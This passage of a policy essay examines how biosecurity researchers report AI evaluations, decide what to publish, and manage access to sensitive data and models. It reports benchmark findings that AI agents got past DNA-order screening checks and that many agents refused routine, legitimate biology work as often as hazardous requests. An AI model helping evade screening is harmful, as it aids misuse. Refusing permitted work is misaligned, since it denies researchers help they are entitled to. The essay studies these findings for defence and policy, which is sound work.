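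Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score the same reports differently. For most benchmarks, two of them scored the reports independently before the group settled disagreements, and they sent their results to the companies for comment. The study covers only three reports. Its age is a bigger limitation, because the companies have since released several generations of models.

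Other developers probably reported less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta mentioned expert-designed tests and red-teaming but gave no details or numerical results.

There does not seem to be a published STREAM score for any 2026 model report, although newer reports cover more evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report has separate sections for seven biological and chemical tests and for outside evaluations of biological capabilities by SecureBio and the US government's CAISI. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview has sections on expert red-teaming and two uplift trials. Anthropic later admitted doubt about Mythos 5, which is also the kind of uncertainty that developers should disclose under STREAM. A longer list of tests is only a partial improvement, though, because a developer can add a benchmark without explaining it any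 better than the last one.

### Newer guidance

Neither guideline appears to have a second version. Governments have produced related advice, mostly about AI evaluations in general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out best practice among ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The network wants testers to record every change they make to prompts or grading, why they made it and how it affected the results. These records would be very useful for attestation, even if the developer never published them. But the document does not cover the interpretation of results, red-teaming or uplift studies, which are among the hardest parts of a biological assessment to report well.

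*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, starts from the opposite default to the Forum's. It advises evaluators to maximise transparency, then withhold particular details for good reason. It recommends giving different amounts of information to the public, trusted bodies and developers, which are similar to the Forum's audiences. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, the evaluator should explain how it was made and checked, and could add synthetic examples. The developer in the invented case might write a new question about a harmless virus instead of removing half the words from a real question.

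The Canadian advice also addresses uncertainty in scores. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. The advice recommends withholding a large share of the questions, even when they are harmless, because future models could learn the answers in training. It also recommends disclosing any conflicts of interest, which neither the Forum nor STREAM lists as a separate item.

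For uplift studies, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes secure preregistration. Researchers would submit their plans to a government AI institute before collecting data, and independent experts would review the methods. Only approved people could read the plans, so the public would not get a description of the dangerous task. The public could still have some confidence that a company had not changed its standard of success after seeing the results.

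The same proposal would require studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was much too small to meet that standard. If a developer reported a similar study as "no significant difference" without saying how likely it was to miss a real effect, the result would sound far more reassuring than it was.

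## How do research groups decide whether to publish a finding?

Reporting guidelines describe what a good report contains, but someone still has to decide whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. According to Atanda and colleagues, many institutions have no systematic way to decide this. In October 2025 they published a procedure for the Meselson Center, the part of RAND that studies biological threats, and they hope other institutions will build on it. Researchers who published AI evaluations in 2026 mostly decided for themselves and explained the decision in a paragraph or two of the paper.

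### The Meselson Center's two forms

Atanda and colleagues searched the literature, consulted RAND experts, and tested their questions in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects. The procedure covers subjects that the US government's pathogen lists omit, such as AI in biology. It deals only with hazardous information, so a group that handles live pathogens would need further rules.

The lead researcher fills in two forms. Part I accompanies the project proposal and usually takes less than half an hour. Its first question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known one or make an existing one worse. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the follow-up questions, but one who answers "yes" or "maybe" has to describe the information, who could exploit it, what harm it might cause and how severe that harm would be. They also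 propose precautions and explain how they plan to share the results.

Part I also has a section on benefits, where researchers consider how the information could help people counter the harm, and what unrelated benefits the world would lose if nobody did the work or the results stayed secret.

Researchers complete Part II once the project is under way, within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint. The delay gives them time to see what kind of hazards the work is producing. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four call for a likelihood on a five-point scale. Others cover whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. Few biologists know much about tracing an attack, so "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions, which the centre's leadership is supposed to examine more closely.

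At the end of the project, before publication, the researcher completes both forms again. The centre compares the new answers with the old ones to look for unexpected hazards. Atanda and colleagues expect this round to be quick because most teams can copy their earlier answers, but a researcher who does so is unlikely to look hard for new hazards.

### From scores to a decision

Likelihood scores run from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and consequence scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Atanda and colleagues adapted the likelihood scale from one that US intelligence analysts use, merging its seven ranges into five. The research team averages its answers for each score, converts the two averages into "anchored" scores and finds the matching cell on a five-by-five grid. Each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

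| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed, with no restrictions |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In Atanda and colleagues' example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. These scores put it in the intermediate group, so the team would finish the work and publish its results but leave out the methods and any sensitive datasets.

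That outcome would be awkward for an AI evaluation, because readers would have a score but not the methods behind it, and the procedure has no equivalent of STREAM's attestation. The centre could add one, since the recommended actions are only a starting point.

Leadership relies mainly on the grid, but also reads the researcher's written answers and weighs the benefits. But nobody scores the benefits, so a very useful finding and a useless one can end up in the same cell of the grid.

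### Why the grid can mislead

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a grid like this is a crude approximation, especially when the probabilities are small. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose two projects could each help someone carry out an attack that would kill one million people. For project A the chance of this happening is 0.01%, and for project B it is 1%. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the harm:

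- Project A: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths
- Project B: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths

Both probabilities can fall into the lowest likelihood range, and the harm is the same. The two projects therefore share a cell and get the same recommendation, even though project B's expected loss is a hundred times larger.

Atanda and colleagues worry mainly about overreacting, because unlikely but catastrophic events can land in the intermediate group even when the threat deserves little concern. The grouping can also lead to underreacting. Project B would be in the same group as the study that scored 3 and 2, and removing the methods section seems a weak precaution against 10,000 expected deaths.

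They recommend extra care in this corner of the grid, including direct calculations of expected loss and comparisons with other unlikely disasters. These methods only help if someone can tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance. An expert's estimate for a kind of attack that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the calculation would then look more precise than the grid without being more accurate.

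### Who decides

The researcher scores their own project, and the centre's leadership makes the final decision. Leadership can pause or stop a project at any stage. If a hazard looks new, severe or hard to judge, leadership can convene a review board that includes outside experts. The board might recommend full publication, a version without the dangerous parts, restricted sharing or no publication. Its advice isn't binding, and "all decisions remain internal to the Center".

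This leaves a conflict of interest. A researcher who wants to publish has a reason to answer "no" to the first question, and leaders benefit when their centre publishes important work. Leadership must approve a "no", which helps, but outside experts see only the cases leadership sends them. Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions log their decisions and consider publishing anonymised summaries or statistics. Without some disclosure of this kind, nobody outside the centre could tell whether it withholds too much or too little.

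*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more public arrangement. A review committee would meet for each decision to restrict something and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
2. how plausible and how large the harm is
3. whether a milder step, such as removing details, would be enough
4. how much the group will disclose
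5. when, or under what condition, the committee will reconsider

A public log would list the committee's members, the kinds of material they withheld and the date of the next review. Anyone could challenge the restriction. RAND could adopt these measures without revealing hazardous details.

But the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so a group that didn't notice its result was dangerous would never convene it. The Meselson Center's forms are better in this respect because every project has to go through them.

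### Two uplift studies

Five papers from 2026 show what authors have done in practice. The contrast is sharpest between the two large studies of novices.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or at SecureBio, studied two groups. Ten people without science or engineering backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one computer task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and those with AI could choose among several leading models from the first half of 2025.

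People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The reported fourfold improvement is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The two groups did about equally well on the eighth set, perhaps because the researchers had given both the most important scientific paper. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

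Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so these participants probably weren't getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of having difficulty with the models' safeguards.

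Zhang and colleagues admit in their impact statement, a short section on the paper's effects on society, that the study creates an attention hazard because people learn from it that an AI model can make up for missing expertise. They justify publishing it under a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that concealing the result would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who need to respond. They left out operational details and reported mainly aggregated results. In the acknowledgements they thank colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio for feedback, but they don't mention any outside review of the decision to publish, either there or in the impact statement.

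Hong and colleagues arranged much more scrutiny for their laboratory trial. Of the 77 novices with AI, four completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, they estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. Plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

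An advisory board of ten experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing and "authorized publication". Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and the philanthropy Sentinel Bio, had one representative each on the board. The Forum's member companies had an obvious interest in a reassuring result, but the conflict is fairly small because the Forum had only one of the ten seats. Three other members, Sarah Carter, Samuel Curtis and Claire Qureshi, had helped draft the protein-design commitments. Hong and colleagues name all ten members but do not describe the board's reasoning or any changes it asked for.

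Hong and colleagues also reduced the hazard before they had any results, which is Lewis and colleagues' first recommendation. They used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that the steps did not together form instructions for making a dangerous virus. This let them publish their advance plan, statistical plan, analysis code and exact standard for passing each task. Their statements on data and code do not mention the participants' conversations with the models.

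### Three benchmarks

Deciding whether to publish is harder for benchmark developers, because the questions themselves can be hazardous. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents, running each ten times, on three kinds of task: designing pieces of DNA, getting past the checks on DNA orders and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists who could also program spent 175 hours on the same tasks.

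On each task, every model that answered enough questions to be scored beat the median expert. The best models scored 100%, 78% and 100% on the three tasks, compared with expert averages of 33%, 22% and 20%. Several models refused to answer some or all of the questions about DNA checks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have held the experts back, since biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software rather than by writing code. The robot result also held in a real laboratory, where a model's instructions worked in all three attempts.

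Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for the task on DNA checks. They acknowledge an attention hazard but argue that the tasks cover capabilities "already documented in public literature", that the paper measures abilities without adding new ones, and that the benefits of systematic testing outweigh the risk. Colleagues at SecureBio commented on the manuscript. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference, but Liu and colleagues do not report whether reviewers considered the hazard.

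*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) examined when AI agents refuse to help. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 evaluations, of which 61 are routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 are fictional requests containing a hazard that the agent has to notice. The 16 tested combinations of a model and the software that runs it refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as dangerous work.

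Only two of the 107 evaluations are public, one of each kind. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to the full set, and their only explanation is that this is "consistent with accepted biosecurity research practice". There is hardly an accepted practice, given that Liu and colleagues withheld only one prompt. It is also unclear why 60 routine tasks from published studies need protection. Stopping future models from learning the answers would be a good reason, but Wintermute and colleagues don't give it. The specialists checked one another's tasks for accuracy and suitability, but this was an internal review of the benchmark, not an outside review of its release.

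*BioDisclose* (2026), another safety benchmark, has a more demanding rule, which is to publish each item only if its scientific value outweighs the extra risk of misuse. This takes longer than withholding everything, but it avoids keeping a harmless question secret just because it belongs to the same set as a dangerous one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the fullest ethics statement, in *DRYLAB-Bench*. They asked 15 models to propose a small change to a protein in each of 30 problems, and scored the proposals against 187,695 measurements that other scientists had already made. Without tools, 67.6% of the proposals scored as riskier than the average measured change, and 21.4% were among the riskiest tenth. With specialist biological tools, 23.5% were among the riskiest tenth. Random guesses would put about 10% in that group, so the models clearly did better than chance, but the tools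 made only a small difference on this measure. A change to a single protein, tested in one type of experiment, is also very far from being a weapon.

Wang and colleagues defend the benchmark on three grounds: nobody had to make anything dangerous, because the laboratory measurements already existed; all the sequences and measurements are public; and they will share the prompts and answer keys for the most severe scenarios only with verified researchers and AI developers. They also obtained consent from the experts who checked the scenarios and let them opt out of distressing ones. The institutional ethics rules they followed protect those experts but do not address public safety.

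The plan has a gap. In a separate statement on reproducibility, Wang and colleagues promise to release their logs and the models' raw outputs, and the only exception they mention is for high-risk prompts. A model's answer to a dangerous question can be more hazardous than the question itself. They may intend to withhold those answers too, but readers can't tell, and an outside reviewer would probably have asked about this.

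| | What the authors withheld | Main justification for publishing | Reported outside review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Operational details | Early warning; aggregated results | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Nothing stated | The board's approval | Advisory board of ten, including two funders |
| Liu and colleagues | One task's prompt | Already public; helps developers and policymakers test models | None |
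| Wintermute and colleagues | 105 of 107 evaluations | Helps developers adjust refusals | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts and answer keys for the worst scenarios | Already public; no physical experiments | None |

### "The information is already public"

Wang and colleagues can make this argument most strongly, because anyone can download the measurements behind their benchmark. But the databases don't show which measurements would interest an attacker. Wang and colleagues added that information when they picked the proteins, matched each one to a harmful aim and arranged the scores so that a higher number meant more risk. They seem to recognise this, since they plan to restrict the answer keys for the worst scenarios even though every measurement in them is public.

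Liu and colleagues' argument fails for the DNA-check task, one of the three they tested. They write in the impact statement that public literature already documents the capabilities they tested, but in the results section they attribute the models' weaker scores on this task to the lack of a published method for it. Withholding the prompt was sensible, but the reason has to be that the task is hazardous, not that it is well known.

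Public information can also be dangerous. Atanda and colleagues recount how Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. The group set up a rudimentary laboratory using methods from papers that were "already public", but never carried out its planned attack. Open literature can therefore help people who want to cause harm, though it may not be enough for them to succeed.

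Lewis and colleagues ask the more useful question of how much a new publication adds to what a particular attacker could already find. AI has probably reduced how much a simple compilation of public facts adds, because a capable model can do much of the searching. The reduction is smaller if the model refuses to help, and smaller still if the compilation depends on expert judgment that the attacker lacks.

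### "The results are aggregated"

Averages protect against the most obvious hazard. Nobody can carry out a laboratory procedure because they know that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%.

Aggregated results don't protect against attention hazards, as Zhang and colleagues admit. Reading that novices outscored experts, and that most of the novices had no apparent trouble with safeguards, might encourage someone with bad intentions and no training. This effect is hard to measure, and it may be small, since news outlets have made similar claims about AI for years.

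Results for individual models are a bigger problem. Liu, Wintermute, Wang and their colleagues all report how often particular models refused. Wang and colleagues also show how well each model's safeguards held up under different conditions. These numbers, like SecureBio's refusal figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, are useful to attackers as well as to people judging the safeguards. None of the three groups weighs this risk when explaining what it withheld. They could have warned the developers and published the models' names later.

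Publishing more detail can also be harmless. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy separately for each set of tasks, so readers can see that the benefit of AI disappeared on one of them. Reporting only a single average would have hidden this without making anyone safer.

### "Early warning helps defenders"

A public warning is useful if defenders can act on it and would not have heard it otherwise. By the time Zhang and colleagues published, the models they had tested were many months old and had been in public use throughout, so the warning came too late to influence how companies released them. It could still help governments decide what to require of future models, and officials are unlikely to act on evidence they have not seen.

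Liu and colleagues cite major AI companies' use of ABC-Bench before releasing models as a benefit of publishing. But the companies were already citing its results in 2025, before the paper came out, so they evidently didn't need the paper. Publication instead helped policymakers, smaller developers and outside scientists, who can now see what those scores measure. That is a good reason to describe the tasks in general terms and publish the experts' scores, but a weaker reason to publish anything that only a tester would need.

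Defenders can often get the warning first, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra. This works less well for a finding like Zhang and colleagues' that AI helps novices with biology, because no single company can fix the problem. Publication is then probably the only way to reach everyone who might have to respond, though the details could still go to a smaller group.

Hong and colleagues' trial showed defenders that laboratory work was still a serious obstacle for novices in mid-2025, which could stop governments from spending money on the wrong problem. The attention hazard is low because an attacker would find the result discouraging. The danger is instead that people will keep relying on the result after the models have improved.

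### What outside review adds

The study with the more reassuring result had a board that could block publication, while the more alarming one reports no outside review. This is probably a coincidence, since Hong and colleagues' board was advising them before anyone knew the results, but the more alarming study had the greater need for review. Authors want to publish for ordinary reasons, such as their careers and future funding, and benchmark makers also want people to use their benchmark. Those incentives are strongest when a finding is dramatic, which is also when a second opinion matters most.

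Outside reviewers have their own bias, usually towards caution. The DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Microsoft drafted a report on a sensitive pilot project and had it reviewed. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, James Diggans of Twist said that reviewers' opinions ranged widely and tended to reflect how much risk each person would tolerate. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because authors may keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied. Reviewers are also more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous paper than for blocking a useful one.

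Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards and a structured way to argue about them. The Meselson Center's scores could help, despite the grid's flaws. A reviewer who wanted to delete a paragraph would have to say whether they thought misuse was more likely, or its consequences worse, than the authors did, and the authors could answer that specific point. None of the five AI papers gives such estimates for its own publication.

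Experience at scientific journals suggests that review does not have to lead to suppression. After the dispute over H5N1, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee of experts from different fields to examine potentially dangerous papers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies that the society had asked authors to make changes but had not rejected any papers on safety or security grounds. The lack of rejections could mean either that few submissions are dangerous or that the committee is lenient.

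A journal's committee can't do much about AI evaluations that authors post as preprints, so the review has to happen earlier, within the project. Hong and colleagues' board is the best model in these papers, though it would be better if its members published a short account of what they considered and whether they disagreed.

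## Who should get the details that are not published?

Details too dangerous to publish are often useful to somebody. A DNA supplier needs to know which orders its software would miss, and a scientist who doubts a finding needs the data to check it. Under managed access, people can get the data, code or model only after someone has checked who they are and why they want it. This could have helped with botulinum toxin H, where withholding the sequence left few laboratories able to test a claim that proved wrong. The best-documented scheme came from a Microsoft study of DNA orders. Others have since proposed similar controls for biological AI models and their training data.

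### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project used AI-redesigned sequences to expose a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders, and its makers then patched the weakness.

The project began as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was organising. He and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann wrote an internal report, which Horvitz dates to 27 October 2023 in *The Paraphrase Project*. In a Microsoft Research podcast, he recalls quietly showing it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a term from software security for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about and so have had no time to fix.

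Horvitz then asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle such flaws. They usually tell the people who can fix the problem and publish only after it is fixed. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the team worked in confidence with two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and with makers of screening software. Jacob Beal, whose company RTX BBN is one of those makers, asked early on whom it was safe to tell. The team decided it could tell anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. That was sensible, but it also shows that secrecy could do little against an equally skilled attacker.

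According to Wittmann, the first patch took a week or two. The team spent about ten months in all on testing methods and broader fixes. Around July 2024, it informed the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations. A preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full paper on 2 October 2025.

The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others thought the possible consequences were too severe to share any of it. When the team sent *Science* a version with the sensitive parts removed, the peer reviewers asked for some of those parts back. In response, the team proposed what Horvitz calls "perpetual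 gatekeeping", in which a committee would control access to the sensitive material indefinitely.

### How the access system works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the unpublished details. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to their request and includes a promise not to disclose the material.

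Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says the team borrowed from the checks DNA suppliers already run on their customers. The team intends to give most scientists access and to look for reasons to refuse someone. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS promises to give rejected applicants its reasons and to let them reply.

The team sorted the sensitive material into three tiers. The first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds their screening results, and the third contains the software. For each item, the team asked how much it would help an attacker, given that the underlying design tools were already free to download. This test is close to the one Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2018, and it led the team to publish more. Alexanian notes that the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out.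 Even the preprint had impressed protein designers who had signed the 2024 commitments, because earlier warnings about AI and biosecurity had often included very little data.

Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and running the scheme permanently. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. The terms also provide for releasing the material once the risk has subsided, although Microsoft's announcement does not say who would decide this or how.

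Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many requests the scheme has received, how many were approved or how long decisions take, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives legitimate scientists what they need. The team did find it useful enough to use again. When Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, in July 2026, they withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed requests to IBBIS.

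The arrangement is also less independent than it sounds, because Alexanian co-wrote the *Science* paper and Microsoft pays for the scheme. A scientist who suspects the paper is wrong has to request the evidence from an organisation with a stake in the paper. The committee may well be fair to critics, but publishing a list of its members and decisions would make that easier to believe.

Still, this is a much fuller plan than most researchers have offered. The groups that withheld benchmark questions in 2026 could use a similar one, since a promise to share with "verified researchers" leaves open who will verify them in ten years.

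### NTI's framework for biological AI models

Only a few specialists want the dataset behind one paper, but thousands of people may want to use a popular biological AI model. Checking all of these people as carefully as IBBIS does would be slow and mostly pointless, because most biological AI models pose little risk.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks that depend on how risky the model is and how much of it the user receives. Carter and Butchello wrote the framework for NTI after six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and an online workshop. Someone who downloads the full model, with its code, training data and weights, can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If people instead use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that stays on the host's computers, the host can watch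 for unusual use and cut them off. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow API access to a model with the checks that apply to downloading a model one risk level lower.

| Risk level | Carter and Butchello's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
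| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that escape immunity | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

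An identified user has a working email address or phone number and belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such models. To establish that a user has a reason to need the model, the developer would confirm their identity more firmly, perhaps with a video call or a government-issued document, and look for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or a company with a relevant mission. To verify a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or institutional approval, or speak to a colleague who knows about the plans. DNA suppliers often require more for their riskiest orders, including a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

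Setting the risk level is the hardest part. For developers who can't get expert help with it, Carter and Butchello offer a list of misuse scenarios. Their reasons for moving a model up a level include the use of new experimental data to train or test it, designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. Two developers could easily place the same model at different levels, and the framework does not name anyone to settle the disagreement.

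Evo 2 looks much like the level 2 example, but anyone can already download it. Asking for an institutional email address first would have been little trouble for its users. It might not have achieved much, though, because the framework relies on a licence to stop a level 2 user from passing the model to strangers, and an attacker would ignore the licence. For levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello would forbid any further sharing. They also suggest a much stronger barrier, which is to let approved users work with the weights only on a protected system that doesn't let them download the weights.

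### The burden on users and developers

Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought simple registration would not be a significant burden. Scientists already register to use GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, which requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. The higher levels require more of users, but few models should reach them.

Developers have a harder time because somebody has to read applications for as long as the model is in use, which is difficult in a university laboratory where students and junior researchers keep leaving. Hosting an API also costs money. One unnamed organisation in the case studies, planning a scheme very similar to IBBIS's, expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly to pay lawyers for the agreements, since there is no standard licence to copy.

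Carter and Butchello propose sharing the work. Funders would pay for computing, and a platform could host many models and check users on behalf of all their developers. Jaime Yassif wrote for NTI in early 2026 that the organization plans to define the risk tiers more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

Money would not remove the career incentive. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that universities took years to start rewarding scientists for open-source software. Most committees still wouldn't count a restricted release as a comparable achievement, so an academic who follows the framework could do extra work and get less credit. Funders might change this by making managed access a condition of grants for the riskiest models, because scientists could then point to the requirement.

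### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Restricting a model achieves little if someone else can train an equivalent one from public data. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches any developer.

Evo 2 is their main example. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. However, later training can partly undo such an exclusion.

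These results are evidence that training data affects what a model can do with viruses. They also show the limits of leaving the decision to each developer, especially when the weights are public. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers shouldn't have to decide alone which data is too dangerous. They argue that releasing a model openly would be less worrying if the riskiest data were secure, because fewer people could use that data to train it further.

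Their proposal would not have protected Evo 2, though, because it covers only newly created data, and scientists have been publishing virus genomes for decades. Yassif defends this limit by arguing that removing public data from the internet would probably fail and could harm research and public health. The rules could still matter for later, more capable biological AI models, because most of the data those models will need does not exist yet.

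### Restricting the most concerning pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with an accredited identity |
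| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

Secure environments called trusted research environments already exist for medical records. In England, researchers using OpenSAFELY send their code to the data and receive only results that someone has checked. The same approach could work for pathogen data, but the system would also have to block the export of weights from models trained on the most hazardous data. Scientists could then train and use a model without possessing a copy of it. Nobody has yet shown that this works for very large training runs, which need far more computing power than most medical research.

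*Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, estimates that the restrictions would affect 1% of biological data, the part that connects pathogen sequences to dangerous properties. That description fits the upper levels better than level 1, which includes plain genome sequences from any virus that infects a eukaryote. If a regulator applied level 1 as written, a botanist with a new plant virus might have to put its genome behind a registration page. The 1% estimate may therefore understate how many scientists the rules would affect.

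*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article in *Science*, makes the case for policymakers. It builds on a statement that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. Those researchers supported preventing the misuse of biological AI, including by controlling data, but did not endorse these five levels. The main worry is specialist models, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports Pannu's view that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern here.

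An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules in the United States. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to be objective enough that local committees rarely have to use their own judgment, and to cover private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House science office draw up a framework for controlling biological data. In a memo for EBRC, Judd (2026) argues that a federal managed-access system could also make data easier to find and combine, since American biological data is scattered across incompatible collections. EBRC had earlier objected that such controls were probably not feasible. A federal system built for new data avoids part of that objection, but scientists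 abroad could still produce and publish the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that other leading countries would have to adopt similar rules.

The science behind the levels is uncertain. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and not just its genome, to become really dangerous. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will do. If larger models can learn the rest from sequences, the strictest rules would protect the wrong data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review from February 2025, cites experts who doubt that leaving out pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often draw on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary and want more experiments on which data matters. Those experiments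 should come before the strictest controls, because the controls would burden scientists even if they were ineffective.

### Delay and outbreaks

Access checks take time. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, says a review may take up to 30 days. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite the NIH process as a mistake to avoid. They want guaranteed response times and appeals to a neutral body, but they do not propose a number of days.

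A month's wait is tolerable for most research but not during an outbreak. WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, and they suggest in *Science* that expert panels could make that decision.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the exemption to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine designers were using their results. WHO did not declare a pandemic until March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions in January, before anyone knew how far the virus would spread and possibly before the panel had met. Much of the research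 would probably have fallen under levels 3 or 4, and the genome might have too, judging by the wording of level 1.

The piece supports the proposal overall, and its only request is an exemption that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. One solution would be to make data on a newly discovered human pathogen open by default for a few months, unless a panel objects. Nobody could restrict the data again after the outbreak, but for a virus that is already infecting people, the benefit to vaccine and drug developers seems likely to outweigh that drawback.

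### Scientists outside rich institutions

Measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried most about the effect on scientists in the Global South and at new or unconventional organisations. A researcher at a small public-health laboratory may have few publications, a personal email address and no grant from a familiar funder. A malicious employee of a famous university would pass the same checks easily.

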